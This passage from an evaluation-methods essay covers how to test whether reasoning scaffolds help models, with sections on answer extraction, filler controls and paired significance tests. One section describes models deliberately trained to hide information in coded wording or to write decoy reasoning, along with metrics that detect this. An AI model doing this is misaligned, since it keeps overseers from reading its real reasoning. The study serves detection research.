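Forcing an answer has its own problems, but asking a model to give only its answer is even less reliable. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested six models on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. With its thinking mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its open-ended replies. In the five models whose thinking mode could be fully switched off, a strict instruction to give only the answer raised the share of open-ended replies that did so from almost zero to about 40%. Average accuracy fell by about 15 points, as we would expect if the models had needed the text they left out.

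The exact wording of a request also matters. Ariel and colleagues tried four ways of asking for the final answer. Switching from one to another changed which model gained more in 13% of model pairs on GSM8K, but in only 1% when the answers were forced.

Lei and colleagues also forced answers by starting the reply with "The answer is" and an open box. The average accuracy of four models fell from 83.9% to 74.7% on yes-or-no questions, and from 83.8% to 32.8% on open-ended ones. Some of that large drop is an artefact of the scoring program, which counted only the first box. Models sometimes left the box empty, never closed it, put their working inside it, or gave one answer and corrected it later.

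Starting a model's reply for it can also help the model. In the study by Ariel and colleagues, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote long replies to only 4% of the MATH-500 requests, so its requested and forced scores should have been similar, but they were 36.2% and 50.7% respectively.

To check how much of the change comes from forcing the answer, researchers can let the model write its normal reasoning and then force the answer in the same way. If this answer is as accurate as the model's usual one, forcing has little effect on accuracy, and a low score without reasoning probably reflects the missing text. Ballon and colleagues included this control, which is how they noticed the bias towards the letter A in Qwen3-8B's forced answers.

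The format of the question also affects the result. Lei and colleagues rewrote one set of mathematics questions in three formats and gave them to Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode off. When the model only had to say whether a proposed answer was correct, 62.5% of its replies contained only the answer. The share was 10.5% when the questions were multiple-choice and zero when the model had to produce the number itself. A multiple-choice test may therefore underestimate how much a model needs to write.

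### Three measures of how a model uses its text

A forced answer shows whether the model can do without its reasoning, but not what the reasoning contributes. The content might matter, or the exact wording, or only the extra forward passes that a longer text provides. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) proposes three measures that separate these possibilities. Each compares p, the probability of the model's answer after its own reasoning, with q, the probability of the same answer after that reasoning is changed.

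- Necessity: remove the reasoning and tell the model not to produce any.
- Substantivity: replace it with the same number of tokens of reasoning about an unrelated task.
- Paraphrasability: have another model reword it without changing its meaning or length.

Necessity and substantivity use this formula:

score = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

If the answer has a probability of 0.9 with the reasoning and 0.3 without it, necessity is about 0.84. If removing the reasoning changes nothing, necessity is zero. Paraphrasability has the opposite sign, so it is negative when rewording the reasoning does harm and zero when it doesn't.

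| How the model uses its text | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the plain meaning | Positive | Zero | Positive |
| Hides information in the wording | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Needs only the extra computation | Positive | Zero | Zero |
| Justifies an answer it already has | Zero | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |

To test the measures, Liu and colleagues trained copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open-weight reasoning model, to misuse their traces in known ways. They used three kinds of puzzle that another small model could rarely solve without written reasoning, such as counting business days between dates. One copy learned to write a derivation even though the prompt already gave the answer. Another wrote in a code that replaced numbers and key terms with other words. A third wrote reasoning about a different kind of puzzle, then gave the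 right answer to the one it was set.

Each measure detected the copy it was meant to, though some signals appeared sooner than others. The paraphrasability signal was strongest early in training and then tended to weaken. The copies were built to be extreme cases, so the experiment doesn't show how well the measures detect milder ones in ordinary models. Liu and colleagues add that removing or replacing the reasoning may simply confuse a model trained heavily on one format, which would make the written reasoning look more necessary than it is.

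The formula also exaggerates small changes when a model is almost certain. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.95 gives a score of 0.67, even though the model would still nearly always give the same answer. Anyone using these measures should report the probabilities as well. The measures track the answer the model gave, whether or not it was correct, so they can't replace a count of correct answers.

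For scaffolds, necessity directly tests for redundant text, while paraphrasability and substantivity help explain a loss in performance. If paraphrasability is strongly negative, a template could harm performance just by changing the wording, even if it asks for the same steps. If substantivity is near zero and necessity is high, the template's content should matter less than how much text it lets the model write. If the argument against scaffolds is right, a specialised model should show near-zero necessity under the free-form prompt.

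### Filler is not always neutral

Substantivity relies on irrelevant text as a neutral substitute for reasoning, but other experiments show that the choice of text matters. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), filler between the question and the answer raised accuracy on systems of equations from 31.1% to 61.0% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18.4% to 36.4% for Kimi K2. The same filler gave no benefit when it came before the question. A researcher who used only filler before the question as a control would underestimate how much a model can gain from having any text at all rather than answering at once.

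Other kinds of filler greatly reduce accuracy. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares 17 kinds on multiplication problems. Lists of animals, fruits or colours lowered accuracy from 90.6% to almost zero. The animal names also made the model stop using the short answer format it had learned from the examples in the prompt, so at least some of this loss was not caused by worse reasoning.

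A sensible experiment would therefore use several kinds of filler and compare each with a forced answer without filler. If filler restores the accuracy lost when the model couldn't write, the model needed more computation but not the steps themselves. If only the model's own reasoning restores it, the model needed the content of the steps.

### Reading the answers again

To tell real degradation from apparent degradation, researchers have to check whether the replies contain correct answers that the scoring missed. Pushkin and colleagues scored the same Qwen solutions at 3.0% with one extraction method and 86.9% with another, and similar problems are common.

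Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, scored five reasoning models on multiple-choice exam questions, using five rules for extracting the answer from a reply. The models' ranking changed depending on the rule. One rule failed to extract an answer from a reply that ended with a clearly stated one, because the model had boxed the text of the option and the rule required its letter.

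An alternative is to show the model its own reply, add the word "Answer:" and let it answer again briefly. This raised scores by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best rule for each model. In a sample of 300 replies where the two methods disagreed, human readers agreed with this method far more often than with the rule.

When asked again for its answer, the model may do more than repeat it. Jo and colleagues found that 2.8–6.8% of the traces reached the 4,096-token limit unfinished. In those cases, the model may use the extra call to finish its reasoning or to guess. They also note that the new answer can differ from the one stated in the reply. For comparing scaffolds, it would be safer to give a separate model the reply without the question and have it copy out the final answer or report that there is none.

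Sometimes the reply contains no answer. In *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a study of models' environmental choices, tight length limits left about 95% of the replies from two reasoning models unusable. When the researchers let the models finish and then extracted the choice in a separate call, at least 96% of replies were usable.

Scoring that marks correct answers wrong can also create an apparent loss. Lee and colleagues found that their scoring program kept missing correct mathematical answers in unfamiliar markup, even after they added software to recognise equivalent expressions. Switching to a language model as judge reduced the measured harm from formatting.

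Such errors can change a comparison in either direction. In the study by Ariel and colleagues, one large Qwen model was asked to answer GSM8K questions directly, and it usually gave the number without the box that the prompt required. Its accuracy was 11.4% when the scoring required the box and 40.2% when it didn't. The strict scoring would make step-by-step reasoning seem to add 85 points, when it actually added about 57. Researchers need to re-extract the answers from every condition by the same method, even where the first scores look plausible, so that such errors don't favour one condition.

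### A worked example

In this invented example, a model answers the same 1,000 questions twice. It gets 880 right with a free-form prompt and 850 with a scaffold, a loss of three percentage points.

| | Right with scaffold | Wrong with scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Right with free-form prompt | 825 | 55 |
| Wrong with free-form prompt | 25 | 95 |

The scaffold lost 55 correct answers and gained 25. The other 920 questions had the same result both times, so they don't show which prompt is better. McNemar's test uses only the questions that changed. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the statistic as:

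(lost − gained)² / (lost + gained) = (55 − 25)² / (55 + 25) = 11.25

If the scaffold made no difference overall, each changed question would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A value of 11.25 or more would occur less than once in 1,000 such experiments. If we treated the two scores as coming from different sets of questions, the statistic would be about 3.9, barely above the threshold. Pairing helps because it removes the variation between easy and hard questions.

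Fagerland and colleagues advise against the "exact" version of McNemar's test because it misses too many real differences. For one set of 161 cancer patients, it gave a p-value of 0.053, while the ordinary test gave 0.033. They recommend the ordinary test or a slightly adjusted form called mid-p.

So far, the scaffold looks harmful. Now suppose that the researchers re-extract all 2,000 answers. They find that 20 of the 55 lost answers were correct but in an unexpected format, and no other result changes. The scaffold's score rises to 870, with 35 answers lost and 25 gained:

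(35 − 25)² / (35 + 25) = 1.67

A statistic this large would occur about one time in five even if the scaffold had no effect. Two of the three points of degradation were only apparent, and the remaining point is no longer statistically significant.

A non-significant difference does not show that the scaffold is harmless. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, a test can fail to find a difference because there is none that matters or because there are too few data to reveal it. Equivalence testing distinguishes the two. Before looking at the data, researchers decide how small a difference would be negligible. They then test whether they can rule out both a larger loss and a larger gain. At the usual 5% level, this means checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the chosen bounds.

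Suppose they had decided that anything under two percentage points is negligible. For N paired questions, the interval is:

difference ± 1.645 × √(lost + gained − (lost − gained)² / N) / N

With 35 lost and 25 gained out of 1,000 questions, the difference is −1.0 point and the interval runs from about −2.3 to +0.3. It includes zero, so the data don't prove harm, but it also extends below −2, so 1,000 questions were too few to prove equivalence either.

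To work out how many they need, the researchers can use a formula given by Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*:

N = (2.80 × σ / δ)²

δ is the difference to be detected, and σ is the standard deviation of the change per question, counting a loss as −1, a gain as +1 and no change as 0. The factor 2.80 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. In the example σ is about 0.245, so detecting a one-point loss would take about 4,700 questions. With 1,000 questions, the smallest loss that could be detected with the same 80% chance is about 2.2 points.

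Many published comparisons don't meet this standard. Kotawala found that one public leaderboard had too few questions to support 11 of 40 differences between models. Researchers can get more information from each question by sampling several answers to it, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula that accounts for this.

A larger experiment could show that both descriptions are true. With 3,000 questions and the same proportions, the scaffold would lose 105 answers and gain 75. McNemar's statistic would be 5.0, evidence of a real loss, and the 90% interval would run from about −1.7 to −0.3 points, entirely within two points. The scaffold would do some harm, but less than the margin the researchers had agreed in advance to tolerate.

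Some studies of prompts already use both kinds of test. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) applies McNemar's test and two-point equivalence bounds to 1,037 questions from an American law-school entrance exam. It doesn't claim equivalence on a separate official test, because 77 questions are too few to support that claim.

### A full experiment

The experiment should compare a reasoning model with the model it was trained from. If a scaffold harms both equally, specialised training is unlikely to be the reason. Researchers should be able to write the opening words of both models' replies, as they can with open-weight models. Ariel and colleagues point out that if researchers can't do this with a model that always reasons, they can only ask it to answer directly.

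The questions should have short, open-ended answers and vary in how many dependent steps they require. Some should use newly invented facts so that the models can't recall the answers. The set also needs hard questions, because if a model can answer nearly everything immediately, its forced, free-form and scaffolded answers will all score close to 100%, and the experiment will provide little evidence about what happens when the model has to work through a problem. Questions that it never solves are equally uninformative.

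Researchers should use separate trial runs to set the question difficulty. If they select questions that the model answered correctly with the free-form prompt, some of those answers will have been lucky. The model would get some of these questions wrong on a second attempt even without the scaffold, and researchers would wrongly attribute those errors to the scaffold.

Each model then answers every question under these conditions:

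1. The free-form prompt.
2. The scaffold.
3. The scaffold's steps rewritten in the model's own style, or the model's own solutions if the scaffold consists of examples.
4. The free-form prompt with irrelevant text added, to match the length of the scaffolded prompt.
5. A forced answer with no reasoning.
6. A forced answer after the model's own free-form reasoning.
7. A forced answer after filler of the same length as that reasoning.

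Testing several wordings of each prompt would help guard against results that depend on a particular phrasing. The order of the conditions should also vary, because a commercial provider may change its servers during the experiment, as seems to have happened in Fan's tests of Claude Sonnet.

Conditions that allow reasoning should have the same token budget, counting both the trace and the visible reply. For a pipeline, the budget should cover all the calls. A small budget can be unfair even when it is equal, because the condition that encourages longer reasoning will run out first. Ariel and colleagues ran eight models with their reasoning modes on and a limit of 30,720 tokens, and the models averaged 85.5% accuracy on MATH-500. Average accuracy fell to 51.7% when they cut the same outputs at 3,072 tokens. The main comparison therefore needs a limit that almost no reply reaches. A second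 comparison at a tight limit would show how the scaffold affects results for a user who pays for every token.

Before interpreting the scores, researchers should check that the scaffold changed the reasoning. If the trace looks the same with and without the scaffold, equal accuracy shows only that the model didn't follow the scaffold.

Researchers should also decide in advance how small a difference counts as negligible and how many questions to use, and they should re-extract every answer in the same way. They should report results for easy and hard questions separately, because a gain on one group can hide a loss on the other. Testing many scaffolds requires a stricter significance threshold. If ten scaffolds have no effect and the tests are independent at the 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one scaffold will seem to have an effect.

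If scaffolded and free-form answers are equivalent and forced answers are clearly worse, the scaffold instruction is redundant but the written reasoning is not. If forced answers are also equivalent to free-form ones, the written reasoning is redundant too, at least on those questions. If scaffolded answers are still worse than free-form ones after re-extraction and with a generous token limit, the harm is real, and conditions 3 and 4 help to show whether unfamiliar style or a longer prompt caused it.

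Showing that the scaffold blocked an efficient internal route would take more than a real loss in accuracy. The reasoning model's forced answers would also have to be more accurate than its scaffolded answers to the same questions. That gap would have to be smaller or absent in the model it was trained from, since otherwise the route could have come from pretraining. If the forced answers were the least accurate of all, the scaffold would have damaged reasoning that the model needed to write down.
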